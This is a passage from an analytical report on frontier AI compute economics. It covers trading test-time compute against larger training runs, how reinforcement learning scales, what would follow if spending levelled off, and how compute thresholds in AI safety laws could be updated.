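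The fixed-level case applies to companies that only want to match an existing model. It also describes OpenAI's base models fairly well between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, if the company did use better methods to make them cheaper. But OpenAI spent the savings on other research and on serving customers rather than cutting its budget, and it returned to larger runs in 2026.

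## Can more computing at answer time replace a larger run?

A developer that doesn't want to pay for a larger run can instead have its existing model use more computing on each answer. Researchers call this test-time compute. On some tasks it can replace a good deal of training, but the developer has to pay for the extra computing with every question.

### How models use it

The simplest method is to have the model reason for longer, writing out more intermediate steps before it answers. Each token takes about the same amount of computing, so ten times as much reasoning takes about ten times as much computing.

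A developer can also have the model make many attempts and keep the best one. If each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a single attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 attempts give a 63% chance that at least one succeeds, and 500 give more than 99%. If the chance is one in a million, 500 attempts give only 0.05%. The system also needs a way to pick out the correct attempt. Software can run tests on a program or check a formal proof, but for most other work the developer has to rely on a majority vote or on a verifier, a second model that scores the attempts. If the verifier scores each step, the system can drop bad attempts early.

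Teams of agents can use far more computing. Latent.Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, used over 20 billion tokens to test GPT-6 Astra. It reported that the model could direct other agents and keep a single thread coherent over billions of tokens. At an assumed $10 per million tokens, a billion tokens would cost $10,000, as much as two million chat replies of 500 tokens each.

*The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) compared the well-known methods for using more computing at answer time. It tested them on eight open models, generating more than 30 billion tokens. The best method depended on the model and the difficulty of the problem. With a well-chosen method, more computing kept improving the results.

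Long reasoning became much more useful once developers trained models for it with reinforcement learning. In 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated that GPT-4o would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining to match o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on three maths and science tests, though the estimates are very uncertain.

Epoch AI studied Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and attributed about half of the gain to the training and half to the longer reasoning. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), looked at the same model and attributed most of the gain to reasoning about 30 times as long. They disagree partly because Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended reasoning switched off, so some of the gain Epoch AI attributes to training also reflects longer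 answers.

### The exchange rate between training and answering

Epoch AI's *Trading off compute in training and inference* (2023) predates reasoning models. It drew on results for five techniques, including repeated attempts at coding problems and search in the board game Hex, and arrived at these rules of thumb:

| Type of task | Training compute saved | Extra computing per answer |
|---|---|---|
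| Most language tasks, unless they need specific facts | About 10-fold | 10- to 100-fold |
| Step-by-step reasoning, or tasks that split into easier parts | About 100-fold | 100- to 1,000-fold |
| Coding and formal proofs, where checking is cheap | 1,000- to 10,000-fold | 100,000- to 1,000,000-fold |

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, tested whether more computing at answer time could replace a larger training run. They trained versions of Google's PaLM 2-S* to revise wrong answers or to score each step of a solution. On 500 competition maths problems, they compared the smaller model with one about 14 times as large that answered only once.

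To make the comparison fair, they gave both options the same total compute. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, a third as much as training on one. If the larger model has M times as many parameters, the smaller one can therefore multiply its answering compute by:

M + 3 × (M − 1) ÷ R

R is the number of tokens a model generates over its lifetime, divided by the number it trained on. If the larger model has 14 times as many parameters (M = 14), the smaller one can use 258 times its usual computing per answer for the same total computing when R is 0.16, but only 16 times when R is 22.

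The smaller model generally won on easy and medium questions, and on some hard ones when R was low. On the hardest questions, extra test-time compute helped very little and the larger model did better. The larger model also did better on all but the easier questions when R was high, as it usually is for a developer with many customers, whose models generate far more tokens than they train on.

The comparison by Snell and colleagues also somewhat favored the smaller model. They sorted the questions by difficulty, which took 2,048 attempts at each one, and left that computing out of the comparison. Their revision model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones when it kept revising, so recovering the correct answers required a vote or a verifier.

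Later results on the same kind of problem were stronger. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) reported that, with the best search method, a model with 1 billion parameters could beat one with 405 billion on the MATH-500 test. The search relied on a verifier, and the test consists of school competition problems with a single right answer, unlike most questions customers ask.

*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) makes a newer estimate from reasoning models' scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced science questions. Models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed 111,300 tokens to reach a score of 70%, and models trained with a tenth as much needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude (about 25-fold), but the token counts differ only 14-fold.

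The difference in computing is probably smaller still. If the number of parameters grows with the square root of training compute, as is optimal under standard scaling laws, the smaller models do about a third as much computing per token, so the 14-fold difference in tokens is about a 4.5-fold difference in compute. That is a much better rate than Epoch AI's from 2023. But the comparison averages the best models in each band, which come from different companies and dates, so some of the difference may be due to better methods.

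Test-time compute can also change how a developer trains a model without making the run any cheaper. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) fixed both the training budget and the compute available for each question. A 7-billion-parameter model can make ten attempts with the compute a 70-billion-parameter model needs for one. According to the researchers' fits, the best choice was a much smaller model than usual, trained on far more than the customary 20 tokens per parameter. The evidence comes from 106 models with fewer than a billion parameters, so applying it to the largest runs means extrapolating a long way.

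### Where substitution stops

More reasoning helps less and less. On Artificial Analysis's index, GPT-6 Astra scores 43 at its lowest reasoning effort, 52 at medium, 55 at both high and the next setting up, and 57 at the maximum.

Ruiloba Portilla found that scores plateaued as models from every half-year examined used more tokens, although newer models could usually use more before reaching the plateau. At any given number of tokens, models with more training compute scored higher. Epoch AI's *Train once, deploy many* also describes trading training compute for answer-time compute as useful only within a certain range, often a few orders of magnitude.

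Longer reasoning is least able to replace training on hard problems, where a developer would most want a larger model, because extra attempts can't help much when a model almost never succeeds. Ruiloba Portilla compared two OpenAI models released on the same day, gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b. The larger one took nine times as much compute to train. On SciCode, a difficult test of scientific programming, each additional token raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. The smaller model gained more per token on tau2-bench, an easier test of tool use.

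Extra computing at answer time also helps more on some tasks than on others. Epoch AI found that reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined. They gained little at creative writing or at guessing where a photograph was taken. Creative writing is hard to train for because it is hard to score automatically, and locating a photograph can depend on facts that a model can't work out by reasoning if it never learned them.

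More training can also reduce the computing needed to answer. In its launch post for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported simulations in which Astra completed 72.6% of a set of computer tasks at about 40 minutes each. GPT-5.6 Sol, released two months earlier, completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes each. 吕 (2026) reports in *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战* ("After training on more than 100,000 GPUs, OpenAI's new model still faces safety challenges") that Astra can do many tasks with less explicit reasoning. The shorter time may not lower the cost, because a larger model uses more computing per token.

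### GPT-5 and the return to larger runs

In 2025, OpenAI tried using more computing at answer time in place of a larger training run for its main product. That February it had released GPT-4.5, which used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, tmychow fitted a scaling curve to Meta's Llama 3 models and found that GPT-4.5 did at least as well as the curve predicted.

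GPT-4.5 was still a poor product. OpenAI charged $150 per million output tokens for it, compared with $15 for GPT-4o, according to Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but o1, which OpenAI probably built on the much smaller GPT-4o, had already reached 142.7. Josh You told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller Anthropic model.

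GPT-5 followed in August and scored 150. Epoch AI estimated that it was the first numbered GPT model to use less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI explained the choice in round numbers. Developers had been spending about $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on later training. With new reasoning methods, the same $2 million could produce an equally good model from only $20 million of pretraining. The $200 million is probably too low for GPT-4.5, since Epoch AI wrote elsewhere in the same analysis that it expected that model to have cost only slightly less than Grok 4, which cost $500 million.

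OpenAI could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5 itself. Epoch AI thought this would have taken too long, because experiments on large models need more computing and OpenAI was under pressure from competitors. Epoch AI also expected the saving to be temporary. Once reinforcement learning was more than a tiny part of the run, developers would have to enlarge the whole run again, and they would have many more chips by then. In September 2025 it predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more compute than GPT-4.5.

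That forecast was right. Transformer had calculated that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern of earlier GPT models. Astra almost reached that level 13 months after GPT-5 came out, with an estimated 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP. Reasoning let OpenAI postpone a run of that size by about a year.

#### The capability record

Progress sped up while OpenAI was postponing a larger run. According to Epoch AI, the highest score on its index has risen 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Individual scores show a similar difference. The best models without reasoning gained 11.4 points in just under two years, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, while the best reasoning models gained 25.8 points in 21 months, from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

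OpenAI's models are the best evidence that more computing at answer time has replaced a larger run. GPT-5.2 scored 27 points higher than GPT-4, though their pretraining losses were nearly the same, so most of the gain must have come from longer reasoning and training after pretraining.

The speedup may be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of it on three of four measures, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as others. All three focus heavily on maths and programming, where software can check the answers. The fourth, WeirdML, showed no speedup. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. It also has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models, so it could have missed a speedup.

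In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee put Astra's score at 166, almost exactly what a gain of 14 points a year since Claude Fable 5 would give. The largest run on record therefore produced about as much progress as the trend already implied. A run that large may have been necessary to keep the trend going, but we can't tell from the scores alone.

### How many queries justify a larger run?

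A larger run costs money once, while extra test-time compute costs money on every query. If both give equally good answers, the larger run is cheaper above this number of queries:

Break-even queries = extra training cost ÷ saving per query

Suppose the larger model answers a hard question with 10,000 tokens. At a computing cost of $10 per million tokens, the answer costs 10 cents. The smaller model was trained with a tenth as much compute and costs $3 per million tokens. The table shows how the break-even point depends on how many more tokens the smaller model needs. For simplicity, the last two columns use the same token prices.

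| Tokens the smaller model needs | Its cost per query | Saving with the larger model | Break-even for a $1 billion run instead of $100 million | Break-even for a $10 billion run instead of $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same number | 3 cents | None | Never | Never |
| 5 times as many | 15 cents | 5 cents | 18 billion | 180 billion |
| 14 times as many | 42 cents | 32 cents | 2.8 billion | 28 billion |
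| 100 times as many | $3.00 | $2.90 | 310 million | 3.1 billion |

If the smaller model uses 14 times the tokens, the ratio in Ruiloba Portilla's data, the $1 billion run pays for itself within a year at about 8 million hard queries a day. The $10 billion run does so at 77 million a day, which would cost $11.8 billion a year to answer with the smaller model.

Anthropic may already spend more than that on serving. If serving costs 20 to 40 cents per dollar of revenue, the range that seemed reasonable from its accounts, the company would spend $14–27 billion a year on it at its third-quarter pace. Hard queries like these would have to make up 43–87% of that bill for cheaper answers alone to repay a $10 billion run in a year. The possible savings are a reason to train a larger model besides the extra revenue it might bring in, and they make a return limit at $10 billion less likely.

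Most questions are probably easier, though. When both models need the same number of tokens, as in the first row, the smaller one is cheaper no matter how many people use it. A developer can send easy questions to a small model and hard ones to a large one, but then only the hard ones help repay the cost of the larger run.

For rare and valuable jobs, adding test-time compute is much cheaper than training a larger model. A research group could spend $1 million on computing for each of 900 difficult problems before its spending reached the $900 million difference between the two cheaper runs in the table. But longer answers take more time, which matters when someone needs the answer quickly. At 100 tokens a second, 10,000 tokens take less than two minutes and 140,000 take 23 minutes, unless the model can make its attempts in parallel.

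Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If costs have followed the same pattern, answering is getting cheaper relative to training, and a larger run will need more queries to pay off.

Growing use favors larger training runs. A developer can train a small model for much longer than usual so that it matches a larger one while using less computing per answer. In an example from Epoch AI, 100 times as much training compute cut the computing per answer tenfold. With enough customers, the savings can justify a very large run even for a fairly small model.

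### Reinforcement learning as a large run

Reasoning models also need training, which may become very expensive. Before September 2024, most language models used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all later training. Epoch AI cited an estimate that developers could increase compute for later training tenfold every four months. At that rate, it would grow from 1% of pretraining compute to 100% in eight months.

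Scaling up reinforcement learning is cheap only while it makes up a small share of a run's cost. If pretraining costs $1 billion and reinforcement learning $10 million, a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning adds 9% to the total. If each costs $1 billion, the same increase raises the total from $2 billion to $11 billion. The first $10 billion run could therefore consist mostly of reinforcement learning. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 suggested that the company had already used about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

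#### Ord's argument

Ord thinks developers will get little for the money they spend on scaling up reinforcement learning. The evidence comes mainly from OpenAI's charts for o1 and o3 on AIME, a maths competition. For o1, 100 times as much test-time compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. On a logarithmic scale, that is half the slope, so matching the gain from test-time compute would take 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The o3 chart fits this estimate. Across the two models, a 10,000-fold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score from about 26% to 88%.

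Ord thinks the cause is a shortage of information. In pretraining, every token of text gives the model a prediction to correct, whereas in reinforcement learning the model may write thousands of tokens and receive a single score. Reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP.

Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the one before. Older work on the trade-off suggests that such an increase improves performance about as much as using 1,000 times as much test-time compute. By Ord's rule, the same improvement would take 1,000,000 times as much reinforcement learning compute. Ord expected perhaps another 10-fold or 100-fold increase after GPT-5, after which gains would no longer be cheap. Further progress would then have to come from longer reasoning, which customers pay for on every use.

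#### Replies to Ord

The millionfold figure depends heavily on how much test-time compute is needed to make up for less training. If offsetting each tenfold cut in training compute takes 14 times as many tokens, as in Ruiloba Portilla's data, matching a GPT-sized step would take about 200 times as much test-time compute or 43,000 times as much reinforcement learning. That is still far too expensive, so Ord's conclusion that reinforcement learning can't replace a whole generation of pretraining holds even if the millionfold figure is 20 times too high.

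However, larger base models make reinforcement learning more efficient. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri et al., 2025) reports experiments that took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In those experiments, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a larger mixture-of-experts model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Pretraining and reinforcement learning therefore complement each other more than they compete, and a developer facing Ord's poor returns could enlarge its pretraining first.

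Poor scaling can also still be profitable. By Ord's own figures, ten times as much reinforcement learning lets a model reach the same score with about a third of the tokens. Serving costs then fall with the square root of spending on reinforcement learning. If R is that spending and S is the cost of serving over the model's life, R + S is lowest when:

R = S ÷ 2

At Ord's exchange rate, a company that spent $0.5 billion on reinforcement learning and $20 billion on serving the model could cut the serving bill to $7.4 billion by raising its reinforcement learning spending to $3.7 billion. That would nearly halve the total. A company with that many customers would therefore save money by making its runs several times larger, if the savings seen on a maths test carry over to customers' work.

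The savings can't continue at that rate indefinitely. Khatri and colleagues found that performance follows an S-curve as reinforcement learning compute, C, increases:

Performance = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

Here R₀ is the starting performance, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 1, a developer gets 91% of the possible gain with ten times C_mid and 99% with 100 times. More compute after that adds almost nothing unless the developer raises the ceiling, for example with a larger model.

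A developer may not know where the ceiling is before reaching it. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) fitted both this S-curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale to training results, and both matched almost perfectly. The forecasts were highly reliable in maths for up to twice the compute already used, and less reliable in coding and planning. Pretraining forecasts reach much further ahead, so paying for a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would be riskier, and a return limit could appear there sooner.

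Ord also wrote when pretraining seemed to have stalled, and OpenAI has since returned to it. The company attributed Astra to "big bets" on both pretraining and reinforcement learning but has not published how much compute went to each.

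## What would follow if spending levelled off while models kept improving?

Suppose spending rises no further after OpenAI's return to larger runs. The largest run keeps costing about $1 billion, Astra's estimated rental cost, and models improve through better methods and longer answers. Training compute would then grow only about 1.49-fold a year, the rate at which chips get cheaper.

### How fast would models improve?

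*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how slower compute growth would affect METR's time horizon measure. An AI agent's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that the agent completes with a 50% success rate. Time horizons doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, and methods improve as researchers run more experiments. After a short adjustment period, this gives:

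Growth in time horizon = γ × (growth in training compute + r × growth in experimental compute)

Growth here means the natural logarithm of the yearly multiple. γ measures how strongly the horizon responds to effective training compute, and r measures how strongly progress in methods responds to growth in experiments. If compute for training and compute for experiments both grow half as fast, the horizon also grows half as fast. Whitfill and colleagues put γ at 0.454 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for r at OpenAI.

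The same formula can distinguish a plateau in final runs from a plateau in all research. The table starts from fourfold growth in both kinds of compute, roughly Epoch AI's estimate of how fast OpenAI's compute grew in 2024 and 2025. The last column uses an extended model in which researchers' time counts for two-thirds of research effort and staff numbers grow 1.6-fold a year.

| What happens to spending | Growth in training compute | Growth in experimental compute | Horizon doubles every | With staff included |
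|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything keeps growing | 4-fold | 4-fold | 7 months | 9 months |
| Only the largest run levels off | 1.49-fold | 4-fold | 11 months | 16 months |
| All research spending levels off | 1.49-fold | 1.49-fold | 24 months | 22 months |

Developers need more compute for experiments each year to keep methods improving at a steady rate, even if final runs stop growing. With a fixed amount, methods would still improve, but by a smaller percentage each year as good ideas became harder to find. If compute for the final run stayed flat, keeping the seven-month doubling would require methods to improve tenfold a year instead of 3.7-fold, and experimental compute would have to grow about 11-fold a year. A developer that wanted to keep up that pace would therefore save very little by capping its largest run.

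The evidence for γ is thin. Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two open families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose training methods hardly change with size. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, but the gains seemed to level off at the largest sizes. When they allowed for this, the forecast delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven.

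The main forecast used OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute growth slows after about 2028. A one-month horizon then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029, and a one-month horizon at 80% reliability is delayed by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them has to happen after the slowdown. The data end before OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall faster in 2026, so the delays are more useful than the dates. The model also assumes that compute limits research. If AI systems can speed up research without much more compute, the delays will be shorter.

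Epoch AI points out that the stock of chips can keep growing for years after spending on hardware levels off, since each year's purchases add to the chips already running. The world's stock tripled in 2025. If buyers had then spent the same amount every year, the stock would have doubled in the first year, grown 74% in the second and 64% in the third, ignoring chips that wear out. A developer that rents its chips would benefit only if the extra supply lowered prices.

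### Could smaller developers catch up?

Smaller firms might still struggle to compete if the cost of the largest runs levelled off. If methods improve 2.1-fold to 3-fold a year and chips keep getting cheaper, a developer could match today's Astra three years from now for $11–33 million, but customers would by then be comparing it with better models.

Whether a plateau helps a rival catch up with the leader depends on whether the rival's own budget can keep growing. Suppose a rival spends $100 million on its largest run, a tenth of the leader's budget, and both firms' methods are equally good and improve 3-fold a year. If both budgets stay flat, the rival is about 18 months behind. If both triple every year, it is only 11 months behind, because each year's run is a larger step up from the last. A plateau therefore lengthens the delay for a firm whose budget can't grow. It helps a firm that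 can double its budget every year, because that firm would reach $1 billion in a little over three years. The same firm would have fallen further behind while the leader's budget was tripling.

A lag of 18 months might also matter less over time. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) argues that extra compute has diminishing returns, including at test time if extra test-time compute works like a multiple of training compute. Under the scaling law with α at 0.05, the rival's removable error is 12% higher than the leader's. The absolute gap shrinks as both errors fall, but at these rates it would take about nine years to halve.

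Paying for the research behind the run is a bigger obstacle than paying for the run itself. Astra took perhaps 4% of OpenAI's research compute budget of about $25 billion. Based on the multipliers from Cottier and colleagues, a follower that copied known methods might need only $1.2–4 billion for all the computing behind a similar run. A developer that wanted to find new methods would need a budget much closer to OpenAI's, and in this scenario most of the progress comes from new methods.

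Followers can also learn directly from the leaders' models through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that this means what a model can do is no longer tied to the size of the original training run. Distillation helps followers stay close behind the leaders, but it is a poor way to overtake them.

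Serving customers should be less of a barrier, because the cost rises with use and customers pay for that use. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, can leave much of the serving to other companies. In May 2026 Epoch AI judged that open models such as DeepSeek's were not far behind in quality, and that demand for them might be surging.

Hardware still tends to go to companies with many customers. xAI trained two of the record-setting models of 2025. In 2026 it agreed to rent Anthropic all of its Colossus 1 data centre, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has more capacity than OpenAI used for Astra, so xAI could have kept it for a very large run, but Anthropic had enough customers to justify paying more for it.

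In one of Epoch AI's 2025 projections, spending levels off, the largest cluster costs $30 billion in 2030, and only one or two developers can sustain that level of investment. About three models a year use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute, compared with 11 if past trends continue. Epoch assumed this concentration rather than deriving it, and in its scenario investment stalls because AI progress disappoints. If models kept improving instead, investors would have more reason to back challengers. The most likely result is a larger group of capable followers behind a few firms with very large research budgets.

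### Which models would the law cover?

Several laws use training compute to decide which models need extra safety measures.

| Rule | Compute threshold | Other tests | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Developer can show that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Strictest duties only above $500 million in yearly revenue | In force |
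| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 operations | Same as California's | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | 10^26 operations | Same as California's | Enacted in 2026 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act | 10^26 operations | Revenue and AI development spending over 36 months | Bill introduced in July 2026 |

The threshold of 10^26 operations dates from President Biden's 2023 executive order, when no model had crossed it. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, sees no strong technical basis for it. Illinois still copied it. The state's main addition is a mandatory independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

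New York is the only state in the table that has tried a cost test. The State Senate's text valued compute for the original $100 million threshold at average published US cloud prices, which is the rental method. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026) removed that threshold in March 2026, along with a provision on distilled models.

The cost test would have made little difference at first, because 10^26 FLOP on Blackwell chips costs about $110 million at 40% utilisation, 16-bit speed and $4 an hour. But as computing gets cheaper, a fixed compute threshold covers runs that cost less and less, while a fixed dollar threshold exempts increasingly large runs. In three years the same run would cost about $34 million, and $100 million would buy 3 × 10^26 FLOP.

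#### What the thresholds would miss

Critics of compute thresholds worry that they will cover too many models as well as too few. A plateau in spending would ease the first worry. Epoch AI projected 235 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030 if trends continued, but only 61 in its plateau scenario. That scenario includes a far more expensive cluster than Astra's, so a plateau at today's level of spending should produce even fewer.

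The second problem would get worse. Astra's estimated compute is 9.4 times the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP. If methods improve 2.1-fold to 3-fold a year, then after two to three years a developer could train an equally good model with less compute than that threshold, and after about four to six years with less than the EU's threshold of 10^25. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* makes the same objection but uses a slower rate, with efficiency doubling every 16 months. At that rate, it would take a little over four years to get below the American threshold. In either case, older and weaker models would remain above the threshold.

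Another gap in the EU and US compute thresholds is that they ignore test-time compute, as Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training*. Ansari suggests that a developer might use it to get from 10^24 FLOP of training what would otherwise take 10^26. Going by the token counts in Ruiloba Portilla's data, that would take roughly 200 times as many tokens per answer. This is too expensive for a mass-market product, but perhaps not for someone with one dangerous and valuable task, provided the smaller model can do it at all.

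As written, the California and New York laws count reinforcement learning and fine-tuning toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. A distilled model has its own training run, but neither law clearly counts the computing that went into the stronger model it learned from. Neither law counts the computing used for experiments.

#### What could replace them

The simplest fix is to update the threshold regularly. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) proposes scheduled reviews with advice from expert groups. The European Commission can already change the EU threshold without new legislation. France and Germany pressed for a higher one to ease the burden on local firms (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*), but by April 2026 the Commission had made no commitment. In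 California, the Department of Technology must send its recommendations to the Legislature by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

Raising a regulatory threshold exempts more harmless models but also lets efficient, capable ones escape, while lowering it covers more of both. Once capability stops following compute, no threshold avoids both errors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let officials raise its thresholds but not lower them. That suits ever larger training runs, but raising the thresholds would be the wrong direction if runs levelled off while methods kept improving.

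Maldonado would have a federal agency define frontier models by their capabilities and update the definition as technology advances. This addresses the risk more directly than a compute threshold does, but a developer can't test a model before training it. Under California's law, the Department of Technology must favour definitions that developers can apply in advance and outsiders can verify, and training compute is easier both to apply in advance and to verify. Test scores also depend on how much computing the tester allows for each answer.

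The EU compromises by using compute to create a presumption and capability to settle disputed cases. But it judges capability relative to other models, so a model as capable as Astra might no longer count as one of the most advanced in 2030, although it would be no less dangerous. In the text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), California's legislators found that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks and require another law.

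*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers instead of particular models. The FRONTIER Act partly takes this approach. It has one tier for developers that spend $1 billion on AI development over 36 months and another for those that spend $10 billion, and each tier also has a revenue test. Spending on experiments counts, so a developer could not leave a tier by shifting money from its final training run to experiments. OpenAI would be far above the higher spending threshold, and Z.ai's spending on research compute, at its early 2025 pace, would just pass the lower one.

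But the bill still covers only developers with a model above 10^26 operations, so it could miss a rich developer with very efficient methods or a small firm with a dangerous distilled model. Spending tests also need better accounts than developers now publish. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) recommends itemised reports of all of a project's costs and compute, because counting only the final training process would let developers leave out much of the work.

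Rules could also apply when people use a model. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests including the computing a model uses to answer in any measure of its performance. A useful measure would have to count computing per task, because by total computing a popular chatbot answering easy questions would score higher than a model spending a week on one attack. Counting per task would mean monitoring what customers do.

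Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of AI models, and found that 15 already have a technical basis in commercial products. None was adequate against a state running its own models, and users can remove a model's built-in restrictions by fine-tuning it. Monitoring each query intrudes on privacy far more than monitoring a training run, and because it relies mainly on the companies that host models, it would miss an open-weight model running on someone's own chips.

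## Which observations would confirm or refute a capital ceiling?

If spending on the largest run did level off, outsiders would first see the cost record stop rising. A funding limit or a return limit could cause this, but so could better methods that make larger runs less attractive, a shortage of chips or power, or a record-breaking run whose cost nobody outside the company had estimated.

### Five explanations for a plateau

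What else happens during the plateau helps to tell these causes apart.

| Explanation | Cost of the largest run | Total research compute | Lending terms | Chip and power prices | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Funding limit | Flat | Flat or falling | Refusals, or much higher interest | Falling, as buyers drop out | Slows |
| Return limit | Flat, often after a larger run disappoints | Flat, or growing if experiments still pay | Normal for strong borrowers | Steady or falling | Larger runs add little |
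| Substitution by other methods | Flat or falling | Rising | Normal | Steady or rising | Stays on trend |
| Physical shortage | Flat, or rising only because chips cost more | Grows no faster than chip supply | Normal for anyone who has chips or power | Rising | Slows |
| Missing data | Flat on record, rising in fact | Rising | Normal | Steady or rising | Stays on trend, led by models with no cost estimate |

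Chip rental prices are the best way to tell a funding limit from a physical shortage. Rents fall when buyers run out of money, because cloud companies are left with spare chips, and rise when chips are scarce. But this test works only for a year or two. If lenders stop funding data centres, fewer open later, and the chips in them become scarce. Someone looking only at prices would then see a physical shortage and miss the funding limit that caused it.

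Substitution and a return limit are harder to tell apart, because in both cases the developer has the money for a larger run and decides against it. OpenAI's choices in 2025 are an example. GPT-4.5's disappointing reception added to doubts about scaling inside AI companies, Transformer reported, and OpenAI then trained GPT-5 with less compute. This fit the pattern for substitution, because OpenAI's total spending on research compute was still growing, as Epoch AI noted, and models kept getting better. The size of the runs alone would have wrongly suggested a return limit. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra 19 months after GPT-4.5.

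A leading model with no compute estimate is a sign of missing data. The clearest current case is Anthropic, whose models have top capability scores but do not appear among the highest compute estimates.

### Thresholds and dates

The thresholds in this section are original to this report and are based on the amortised cost of the final training run, including reinforcement learning and energy, in 2026 dollars. By this measure, Astra cost about $580 million, though the figure may leave out some reinforcement learning.

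Rental cost would be a poor basis because rents move too much. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 an hour for the B200, a Blackwell chip, in late November. At that price, Astra's 260 million chip-hours would cost $2.5 billion, compared with $1.0 billion at the $4 an hour assumed for a very large customer, and a run with about a fifth more chip-hours than Astra could pass $3 billion.

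Each result also needs two independent estimates that start from different facts. One could use the number of chips and the length of the run, and the other the company's accounts. Two estimates that both start from OpenAI's statement about 100,000 GPUs count as one. For models trained on Nvidia-type chips, Cottier and colleagues put the true cost at 0.3 to 4 times their central figure. If two estimates have independent errors of that size, their average should be within a factor of about 2.5 of the true cost. An average of $10 billion would therefore mean a true cost of $4–25 billion.

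| Observation | What follows |
|---|---|
| A $10 billion run at any date | No ceiling exists below $10 billion |
| No $10 billion run by the end of 2029 | Cost has grown less than 2.4-fold a year since Astra, for unknown reasons |
| A $100 billion run at any date | No ceiling exists below $100 billion |
| No $100 billion run by the end of 2032 | Cost has grown less than 2.4-fold a year since Astra, for unknown reasons |

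The 2029 date comes from the slower long-run trend, 2.4-fold a year. Starting from Astra in September 2026:

ln(10 ÷ 0.58) ÷ ln(2.4) = 3.25 years

That puts the $10 billion run in December 2029. If costs grew 3.5-fold a year, it would come a year earlier. If it hadn't happened by the later date, growth would have fallen below both trends, but any of the five explanations could account for that.

A single $10 billion run would refute a lower ceiling, but developers could still spend less afterwards. If the model sold badly, investors and developers might refuse to spend more than $5 billion on a run for years, which would be a new limit set by expected returns.

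#### What confirmation would take

Confirming a ceiling is much harder than refuting one. Four things should all be true over the same three years:

1. The cost of the largest run grows less than 1.3-fold a year.
2. Spending on research compute at the leading developers is also roughly flat.
3. Chips and power are available, so that rents for a given chip aren't rising and a developer with money could lease a large site without a long wait.
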